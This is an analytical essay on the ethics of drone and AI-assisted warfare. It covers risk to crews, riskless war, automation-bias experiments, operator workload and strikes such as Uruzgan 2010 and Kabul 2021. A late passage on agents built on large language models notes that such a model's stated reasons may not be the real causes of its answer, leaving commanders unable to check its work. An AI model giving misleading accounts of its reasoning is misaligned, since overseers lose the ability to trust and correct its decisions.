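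The exception for useful risk is too generous as it stands. In the Second World War, Japan put pilots into torpedoes called Kaiten, with no chance of survival, for what Olsthoorn calls a "rather minimal increase in accuracy". The exception would allow a country with a just cause to do the same, since no safer torpedo was as accurate. A sensible version has to weigh the benefit against the risk.

When commanders weigh the risk to pilots against the risk to bystanders, the duty can favour crewed aircraft. If flying a crewed aircraft kills one pilot in every 10,000 missions, but the crew's better view saves one bystander in every 1,000, then 10,000 crewed missions kill one pilot and save ten bystanders. Strawser can accept this result because the drone does not do as well as the crewed aircraft in that case.

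In his account of just war, Michael Walzer argues that soldiers should accept some of this risk. He thinks merely not intending civilian deaths is too easy, and that soldiers must also try to reduce those deaths, if necessary at some danger to themselves. Olsthoorn gives the example of the Kosovo war of 1999, in which NATO lost nobody in combat while about 500 civilians died. The military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, where the Serbs could have shot at them more easily.

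A drone can fly low and slowly with nobody aboard, so an air force that uses one may not have to choose between protecting its crews and protecting civilians. Olsthoorn argues that insisting on a crewed aircraft in that situation might endanger both the pilot and the people below just to prove the pilot's courage. He concedes that this defence of drones fails where the alternative was not to attack at all.

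### Kahn's paradox of riskless war

The American law professor Paul Kahn thinks that soldiers who face no danger may lose the right to kill. In ordinary war, most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, and many did not choose to fight, yet soldiers on each side may kill those on the other. Kahn's *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) explains this as self-defence, since each side threatens the other. On this view, a side that can kill without facing any danger has nothing to defend itself against, so its soldiers have to act like police, under different rules of engagement and with different institutions deciding on the use of force.

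A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, but a police officer may shoot a suspect only to stop a serious and immediate threat, and must otherwise attempt an arrest.

Kahn calls this a paradox because every army tries to reach a position in which the enemy cannot hurt it. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, point out that armies would then be fighting to reach a position in which they had no right to fight. An army that had almost won would have to stop shooting at an enemy who had not surrendered and might regroup.

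A common reply is that soldiers have long killed from safety with sniper rifles, artillery and high-flying bombers. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's description of drones as one more step in moving a warrior "ever farther from his foe".

This does not refute Kahn. He was writing in 2002, when the United States had only just begun to arm its drones, about an American way of war that already relied heavily on crewed bombers. He could answer that the Kosovo bombing was wrong for the same reason. The long history shows that his principle would condemn much of modern warfare. That is a reason to reject the principle for anyone who finds the conclusion absurd, but not for those who already object to such bombing.

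A better reply is that a target is liable to attack because of what he is doing, whatever danger the attacker faces. Seth Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* summarises Walzer as holding that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. The person who shoots need not be among those threatened. A police marksman on a roof may be safe when he kills a man about to murder a hostage, and hardly anyone thinks that makes the shot wrong. In the same way, a drone crew in Nevada may protect a town from a gunner who is shelling it, even though he cannot harm the crew.

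This reply works well for an enemy who is fighting and less well for one at rest. According to *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that "innocent" in this tradition means "currently harmless". A soldier taking a bath is currently harmless in the ordinary sense. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves had a bathing German soldier in his sights and chose not to fire. Walzer sympathises with Graves. Yvonne Chiu, who teaches at the US Naval War College, answers that war does not have to give soldiers an equal chance. The bather was also a legitimate target under the law.

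Killing the bather is justified only if his membership of a fighting force counts as a threat. That is plausible when he will be back at his gun in an hour, but much less so for a man in a country at peace whom analysts suspect of belonging to an armed group. Kahn's comparison with the police is persuasive in the second case. The attackers should have to show that the man poses an imminent threat to someone and that nobody can arrest him. Their own safety does not make the killing wrong, but it means they cannot claim self-defence, so they have to say whom they are defending.

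### Does someone else's danger count?

Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, tries to keep the idea of mutual risk without condemning most modern weapons. He thinks violence counts as war only if both sides run some physical risk, but they need not threaten each other directly. A bomber crew might crash and a submarine crew might drown, so both are at war even if the enemy cannot reach them. A drone operator on the ground runs no such risk, but Enemark says the operator can still be at war "vicariously", by protecting troops or civilians near the target who are in immediate danger. On this view, a drone strike that protects nobody from immediate danger is not war, and its users cannot rely on the more permissive rules of war.

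The vicarious part of the test is close to defending others, and gives sensible results. The part about crashing and drowning is harder to accept. The target has not caused those dangers, so it is unclear why they should affect whether anyone may kill him. An icy road also endangers an operator driving to work, but that danger would not give the operator a right to fire. Under the test, a submarine crew could also count a cruise missile strike as war because they might drown, while a drone crew attacking the same person from a safe base would need someone nearby to protect.

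Some of the unease is about honour more than rights. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks courage, loyalty, honour and mercy have little place in the work of a remote pilot. Rebera and Wood reply that courage includes doing right when one's comrades would disapprove, and that soldiers have always owed loyalty to people they cannot see. A dishonourable way of killing might still kill the fewest people. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* criticises Neil Renic's 2020 book on riskless war for conflating asymmetry with moral wrongness, though it calls his method balanced.

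### Does safety make war easier to start and harder to end?

Strawser's duty applies once someone has decided to use force, but remote weapons may also influence that decision. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* discusses this as moral hazard, an economist's term for taking more risks when someone else will suffer the consequences. A government that expects none of its own people to die may start wars it could have avoided.

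Similar reasoning applies to ending a war. Casualties give voters a reason to demand that their government stop. Without casualties, a campaign can continue for years because nobody at home suffers from it, while the strikes create new enemies. Olsthoorn reports that a Pakistani Taliban commander said he gained several suicide bombers from every drone strike, most of them relatives of the dead, though the commander had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

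Libya in 2011 is the clearest example of safety affecting how a government decided to use force. Enemark recounts that President Barack Obama did not seek approval from Congress to use armed drones there, on the grounds that no American personnel were deployed and the risk of escalation was low. Two years later Obama acknowledged that the secrecy around drone strikes could shield the government from the scrutiny that sending troops would bring. The problem is not confined to drones, because the United States also fired Tomahawk missiles at Libya, which put no pilots in danger either.

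Making war easier is not always bad. Enemark notes that a government might use drones to stop a massacre that it would otherwise have let happen. Body armour and better field hospitals also make war less dangerous for soldiers, and few people would take them away to make politicians more cautious. It is more reasonable to restrain the politicians directly, for instance by requiring a vote in the legislature before any armed drone crosses a border. Strawser's duty is then compatible with the worry that drones lower the threshold for war, because an officer owes protection to the crew and the legislature decides whether to send them.

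To find out whether drones lower the threshold for using force, researchers would need to compare how governments with and without armed drones acted in similar crises. That is difficult because governments often buy drones when they already expect to fight. Enemark describes how Pakistan carried out its first drone strike in 2015, against militants in North Waziristan, and Nigeria followed in 2016, against Boko Haram. Both countries were fighting those groups before they had armed drones, so drones cannot have started these conflicts, although they may have prolonged them.

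The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals faced the same crisis with either drones or crewed aircraft. He reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that losing a drone led to less escalation than losing a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, saying they would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may therefore lead governments into more confrontations while making each one less likely to escalate.

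A strike that poses no risk to the crew can still endanger others on their side. After an American drone killed General Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and more than 100 troops suffered brain injuries. Leaders who consider only the risk to the crew will underestimate the harm a strike may lead to.

The argument that drones lower the threshold for using force is plausible, and Libya shows how this can happen, but nobody can yet say how many strikes would not have happened without drones. The claim that riskless weapons make wars harder to end is weaker, because the evidence on escalation gives some reason to think the opposite is true of confrontations between states.

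### Does distance weaken restraint?

The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that distance removes two obstacles to killing, a fighter's fear of being killed and a reluctance to kill. He quotes a nineteenth-century French officer who thought fighting from afar was instinctive (Sharkey 2012). Losing the fear may be an improvement, because frightened soldiers shoot too soon, but losing the reluctance would be worse.

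After treating American veterans of Vietnam, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote of "numbed warfare", in which airmen had so little contact with their victims that they did not need to dehumanise them. Tucker-Lowe cites evidence that US Air Force pilots in that war suffered fewer psychological effects than soldiers on the ground. Distance is one possible reason, but the soldiers were also in more danger and saw more of their friends die.

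An experiment can separate distance from danger. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) asked people to operate a machine that they believed was killing ladybirds. Some were in the same room as the insects. Others operated the machine remotely, some believing it was in another room and some believing it was in another state. The machine was fake and no insects died.

People operating an insect-killing machine killed fewer insects when they were in the same room as it, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Believing the machine was in another state rather than another room made no significant difference. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than distance in miles, and called the result the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing.

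The researchers knew that ladybirds are a poor substitute for people, but no ethics board would allow a realistic experiment. Participants did not have to identify a lawful target, and they faced no inquiry if they killed by mistake. An earlier study by Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff (2012), reported by The Psychologist, found that people's killing of bugs escalated, so restraint can weaken for reasons other than distance.

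Even if the result applies to people, it gives little reason to object to drones in particular. The experiment compared being in the room with being somewhere else, and fighter pilots and artillery crews are also somewhere else. If being in another state rather than the next room hardly matters, moving a pilot from a cockpit above Afghanistan to a cabin in Nevada may not matter much either. The finding is more relevant to replacing an infantryman at close range with a remote gun.

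A drone crew may also be psychologically closer to the target than a pilot overhead. Peter Lee, who studied Britain's Reaper crews, thinks the crew of a Tornado jet passing low over an enemy may feel more detached than a Reaper crew, who can watch a man for days before killing him and then watch what happens to his body.

Medical studies do not suggest that remote crews are numb. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft from 2003 to 2011. Doctors recorded new mental health problems, including ones that needed only counselling, at a rate of 25.0 per 1,000 drone pilots a year and 15.9 per 1,000 other pilots. After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

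Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, and 4.3 percent reported symptoms that fitted post-traumatic stress disorder. That is well below the 10 to 18 percent they cite for troops returning from deployment, but well above the rate of less than 1 percent in the operators' medical records. Air crews have reason to hide symptoms from military doctors, who can stop them flying, so the records probably miss some cases.

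These figures show that killing by remote control can hurt the person who does it, at a rate similar to other pilots and lower than ground troops. They are weaker evidence about restraint, because a person may fire too readily and suffer for it later, and some of the stress comes from long hours and rotating shifts.

More direct evidence of restraint comes from Ukraine. In 2023 drones chased a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, along his trench until he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The Ukrainian pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, their officers conferred, and a drone guided him into captivity. Rebera and Wood quote the pilot who first made contact with him: "I still felt sorry for him". One case cannot show how often this happens, but it refutes the claim that nobody can feel compassion through a screen.

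### One gunner and four weapons

The positions are easiest to compare when applied to a single target. In a declared war, an enemy soldier fires a mortar at a town every evening from the edge of a village. One afternoon he is cleaning the mortar, unaware that anyone has seen him. A family lives in a house 60 metres away. He is a lawful target, provided the attack does not do excessive harm to the family.

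| Weapon | Danger to the attacker | Strawser's duty | Kahn's mutual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle at 300 metres | High, especially on the way in and out | Use it only if nothing safer does as well | Allows the attack |
| Remote gun, with its operator 10 km away | Some, from artillery and drones | Prefer it to the rifle if it is as accurate | Allows the attack |
| Predator flown from another continent | Almost none | Prefer it if the blast will spare the family | Allows it only under police rules |
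| Cruise missile fired from a distant ship | Little or none | Avoid it, since other weapons endanger the family less | Depends on whether the enemy can reach the ship |

Strawser's duty does not always favour the most distant weapon. The cruise missile is about as safe for its users as the Predator, but its warhead of roughly 450 kilograms could kill the family, and its crew might not see a child walk up to the mortar. The remote gun may be the best choice if it can get within range.

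Kahn's test judges the same attacks by whether the crew is at risk, which has nothing to do with the gunner, the town or the family. If the enemy acquired a missile that could reach the Predator's crew, the crew would gain a right to kill the gunner that they lacked the day before. That is hard to believe, because the reason for killing him is to protect the townspeople, who need the same protection in either case.

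The attacker's safety affects how careful the attacker has to be. If a woman from the house brings the gunner some tea, the rifleman may have to decide at once whether to fire, because a patrol could find him at any moment. The operators of the remote gun and the Predator can wait until she leaves. Rebera and Wood think such operators should get difficult decisions right more often and have less excuse when they get them wrong. But if evening comes and the gunner picks up a shell, further delay puts the people in the town at risk.

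Suppose the war ended a year ago and the gunner is at home, suspected of planning to join another armed group. He is no longer shelling anyone, so the main reason for killing him has gone, and a government that respected Kahn's police rules would try to arrest him. The rifleman could do that, but the Predator can only find him and kill him. A government with a Predator overhead may be tempted to decide that an arrest is impossible.

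## How well human authorisation works in practice

A Predator's crew can wait for a bystander to leave before firing, but waiting does not help if they have misidentified the target. Armed forces want a person to approve each attack so that someone catches such mistakes, judges whether the attack is lawful and answers for it afterwards. Psychologists have mostly tested how well people catch mistakes, because they can study that with volunteers and simulated targets. The best evidence on legal judgement and accountability comes from real strikes.

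### Wrong advice from a machine

Software increasingly identifies the target for the person who approves an attack. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had confusing displays, too little training and about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007).

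People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

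*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes an early experiment on choosing Tomahawk missiles of the type that people can redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 students a printed table of missiles and asked them to choose one for a new target, once with a computer's recommendations and once without. Half the students also had intelligence that the computer had not taken into account, which made its top choice wrong. The recommendations made the students faster but not more accurate overall. Students with a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those with a right one, though their problem may also have been harder because they had an extra fact to consider. The designers decided that their next prototype would rule out unsuitable missiles but would not recommend one.

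Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to a robot whose advice is random. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they never learned whether it was.

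| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when it had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is worse than guessing, which can happen when people reverse mostly correct answers. Participants seem to have tried hard. According to UC Merced's *Study*, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. People who had first answered "civilian" were less willing to change their minds than people who had first answered "enemy".

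Giving way to the robot was reasonable for anyone who thought it was good at the task. Suppose a person is right 65 percent of the time, believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time, and expects their errors to be unrelated. When the two disagree, the person should expect to be right only about 32 percent of the time. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to think so highly of a machine whose results they had never seen. An officer with a new targeting system could make the same mistake unless someone has measured how often the system is wrong in similar conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards to make sure that users understand a system's limits.

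Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice. This may not be enough, because their own participants had already committed to an answer and still deferred to the machine. The task also does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, as the researchers stress.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a slightly more military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one by its shape. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of the suggestions. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least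 background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them careful.

About half of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants had also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who follows it too much.

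Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with an AI adviser and the public in 9.0 percent. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

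Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent, and people who can see the answer themselves are harder to mislead. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

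Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure seems to include cadets who were right from the start and simply kept their answer after the AI confirmed it. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it is very unlikely to have left out the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

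People may trust machines less to judge moral questions than to identify what a picture shows. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethical decisions, reports that participants often doubted whether a computer program could understand right and wrong. None of them mentioned following its advice blindly. However, these are self-reports, and people do not always know what has influenced them.

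### How many weapons one person can supervise

Armed forces would like one person to supervise many weapons, which leaves less time for each decision. Cummings and colleagues summarise another experiment, by Cummings and Guerlain, in which operators could control up to twelve Tomahawks in flight. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operator only had to match them with targets. A similar study estimated that one operator could control at most five uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences.

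These limits shrink once researchers allow for the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that including these waits cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 percent. The main cause was that operators had lost track of the situation and had to catch up. A fall of that size would reduce a limit of twelve missiles to four. Even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected, the predicted number fell by 36 percent.

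Giving operators only a veto saves them time but makes mistakes more likely to get through. Cummings and colleagues describe experiments with up to four drones in which people who had to approve each action performed better and understood the situation better than people who could only veto it. Operators can also come to approve actions out of habit. In a test with simulated combat drones, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct and attacked more objects that were not targets.

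In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey rejects giving a person only a veto, as he did in the dispute over ATLAS. He also rejects software that picks one target for a person to approve. He might accept a list of targets if the operator has time to deliberate on each, though he warns that people tend to choose whatever the software ranks first. Ideally, he wants someone who knows what is happening around the target at the time of the attack and can stop the attack quickly. Many attacks by crewed aircraft would not meet this standard. In the 2003 B-1 strike in Baghdad, for example, the crew could not see who was in the buildings.

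### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The US military counted at least 15 dead, while Afghan elders counted 23, including two small boys. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours while video analysts in Florida watched the same footage, and no software had proposed the target.

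| Who | What they believed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Special forces captain on the ground | Fighters were coming to attack his team | Intercepted radio talk of a Taliban gathering, and the Predator crew's reports |
| Predator crew | The passengers were fighters | A large group of men was travelling before dawn near American soldiers, and the crew thought they saw weapons |
| Video analysts | At least one child was present | They thought they could see one |
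| Helicopter crews | The vehicles were a confirmed target | Others had identified them |

The crew interpreted almost everything as a sign of hostility. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took this as further evidence that they were Taliban. When the vehicles turned away from the American team, the people watching thought this was an attempt to outflank it.

The analysts' report of a child was the best chance to prevent the attack. The crew doubted it, and later messages referred to adolescents instead of children. The crew considered adolescents old enough to fight. The captain authorised the attack believing that the vehicles held only men of fighting age. The helicopter crews stopped firing after they noticed brightly coloured clothing and realised that some of the survivors were women.

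Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US Army. He criticised the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and command posts that had failed to question it. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, disciplined six officers.

Four groups of people took part in the decision, but they were not four independent checks. Four independent observers who each miss a mistake one time in five will all miss it only one time in 625, but if three of them rely on the fourth, they will all miss it one time in five. The Predator's long surveillance gave the crew time to notice their mistake, but they used it mostly to find support for what they already believed.

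### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack.

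They had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Corolla. That morning, drone crews saw one at a building they linked to the group and followed it for about eight hours. Ahmadi collected a bag, gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers into the car. The people watching thought the containers held explosives, but they almost certainly held water, which he was taking home to his family. Sharkey warns of this kind of error, giving the example of a viewer who sees people loading rakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles.

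A white Corolla is a poor clue in Kabul because it is one of the most common cars there. Suppose the city had 5,000 of them, one was carrying a bomb, and one in 50 of the innocent drivers also carried a bag and loaded heavy containers that day. About 100 innocent drivers would then match the description along with the bomber. The military also relied on Ahmadi's connection to a suspicious building to narrow this down, but it was wrong about that connection.

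General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the error was partly due to poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence in favour of what one already believes. He also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss when watching live. He recommended that someone in the room be assigned to challenge the identification.

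Said found no violation of the law of war. Legality depends on what attackers reasonably believed at the time, so an honest mistake can be lawful. A strike authorised by a human may therefore meet the legal standard and still kill the wrong people.

### Civilian harm from drones and crewed aircraft

In 2013 Larry Lewis, an analyst who had studied classified records for the US military, reported that a drone strike in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. Defenders of drones expect long surveillance to reduce such casualties. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who led an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, suggested that drone crews had less training in how to avoid them.

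Outsiders cannot check the finding because the underlying data are classified. It covers one year of one war, and drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different kinds of missions. For example, strikes by either type of aircraft might harm civilians one time in 100 when the target is fighters in open country, and one time in ten when it is a walled compound. If drones attacked only compounds and crewed aircraft attacked only open country, drone strikes would harm civilians ten times as often, even if the crews were equally careful.

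The comparison is still good evidence against the claim that drone strikes are always more careful in practice. If Lewis and Holewinski are right about the cause, better training could close much of the gap, but it would not correct false intelligence like that which led the crews in Kabul to target the wrong car.

### Deliberate attacks around Kherson

In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone operators had been deliberately attacking civilians in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the river Dnipro from Russian-held territory. The attacks had killed almost 150 people and injured hundreds since July 2024. Operators watched live video as they followed people who were walking, cycling or driving and dropped explosives on them. They also attacked ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks were war crimes and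 that the killings amounted to the crime against humanity of murder.

In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to cover more than 300 kilometres along the river and about 200 deaths. Russia denies that it targets civilians. But the commission had hundreds of videos and testimony from survivors, and so many attacks on visible civilians are hard to explain as mistakes.

Requiring a human to authorise each attack does not prevent crimes that the human intends to commit. These operators had clear video and could call off each attack until the last moment, but they used the video to chase their victims. An autonomous drone would not prevent such crimes either, since a commander with the same intention could send it to attack anyone who moved. Restraint depends on the orders that operators receive and on whether anyone punishes them for murder. The video of these attacks may at least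 help prosecutors.

### Lists of targets proposed by software

Armed forces now use software to search large amounts of intelligence and propose whom or what to attack. A person then approves or rejects each proposal. The best-known examples are two Israeli systems used in Gaza, Lavender for people and Gospel for buildings.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. According to some of them, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts examined each target independently.

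| Question about Lavender | How well the answer is established |
|---|---|
| Did Israel use such software in choosing targets? | Both sides accept that it did, but they disagree about its role |
| Did it mark 37,000 people? | Alleged by anonymous officers |
| Was it wrong about 10 percent of the time? | Alleged, and it depends on whom one counts as a militant |
| Did officers approve targets in about 20 seconds? | Alleged by some officers, denied by the military and doubted by some researchers |

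Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required. They rely on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, and nobody has published records that would settle the matter. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there, and checking that a target was male would have caught very few of these errors. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the approving officers were following a policy that accepted such errors, so the people whom the software wrongly marked would still have been in danger.

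The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven before 2026 matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days, and it helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

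On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said well over 100 people died, most of them children. In March, American newspapers reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to those reports, out-of-date intelligence showed the school as part of the adjacent naval base, to which the building had once belonged.

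Some critics blamed AI because the military was using Maven at the time. The reported findings do not establish that software proposed the school as a target or that anyone approved it unusually fast. An outdated database entry can mislead a human planner as easily as a program. The speed of the campaign could still matter. If one entry in 1,000 is out of date, an attack on 5,000 targets will hit about five wrong places unless someone compares each entry with recent pictures, and a person with only minutes may not do so.

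On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic discusses agents built on large language models, which can plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Suppose a commander asks such an agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent decides which cameras to use, which reports to rely on and when it has enough evidence. The commander then approves or rejects its answer without having made any of those choices.

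Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake. She concedes that it is unclear how much armed forces already use them this way. But a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

A commander's staff have always selected what the commander sees, as the Predator crew did in Uruzgan, but a commander can question a human analyst about a doubtful report and learn over time whose judgement to trust. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but they may not be the real causes of its answer. Davidovic's conclusion is most convincing where the commander cannot check the agent's work against the original pictures and reports.

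### Would a machine have made the mistake?

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through the mountains of Khost in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested the enemy was approaching. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

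In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) nevertheless argues that humans should keep making the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But a street in wartime is full of rubble, frightened civilians and enemies trying to deceive. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to infer what the child intends, whereas, in his view, a computer only compares the picture with statistical patterns.

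His own story is awkward for this argument, because he and his men were inferring intent from context when they shot at their own side. He says AI might have helped by combining the sensor reports and pointing out contradictions. That is a good use for it because it gives a person a reason to look again, which software that proposes a target discourages.

Mary Cummings, the engineer who worked on the Tomahawk experiments, is more open to letting machines decide. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* she recalls an incident over northern Iraq in 1994, when two American fighter pilots looked at two US Army helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. She thinks current AI cannot cope with the uncertainty of a battlefield, but she argues that if autonomous weapons ever proved better than people at choosing targets, armed forces would be obliged to use them. ICRAC,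 a committee of experts that campaigns for robot arms control, mentions in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* the related view that even a limited ability to tell fighters from civilians might reduce harm.

Proving this would take a lot of testing. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble real combat, against people who keep inventing new ways to fool the weapon. Telling one type of helicopter from another is much easier to test than telling whether a child is planting a bomb, because the testers know the right answer and the enemy cannot easily change it. Tests could therefore show that these weapons are reliable against aircraft and ships long before there is good reason to trust them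 in a street.

### Who answers for a wrong approval

Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. He had heard the reports himself, from men he knew, and he could have waited. An officer who approves a target from a software list may have far less information. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and the nearest human similarly takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

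Suppose two officers each approve an attack on the wrong house. One had ten minutes, recent video and the authority to refuse. The other had 20 seconds, a position on a map and orders to process 200 targets in a shift. If the video showed children in the yard, the officer with ten minutes is plainly to blame. The officer with 20 seconds could not have discovered the mistake, but knew that nobody was really checking and approved the attack anyway. That officer deserves some blame, though less than the superior who set the quota and could foresee that a wrong house would eventually be approved.

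Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's bias from an organisation's instructions. If senior people write procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs. A fair inquiry would therefore examine who chose the software, who tested it and who decided how long each approval should take, as well as the operator's actions.

Lawyers disagree about whether machines change responsibility. Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics are wrong to describe autonomous weapons as "deciding" to kill. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that machines deserve scrutiny even if they do not decide as people do, because they change the role of the people who make decisions. The reply fits the officer with 20 seconds to decide, who formally makes the decision but has hardly any part in working out whether it is right.

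The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Requiring a person to approve each attack can solve this problem only if the army gives that person the time and information to judge it. Otherwise, the approver can be blamed for an attack they had no real chance to assess.

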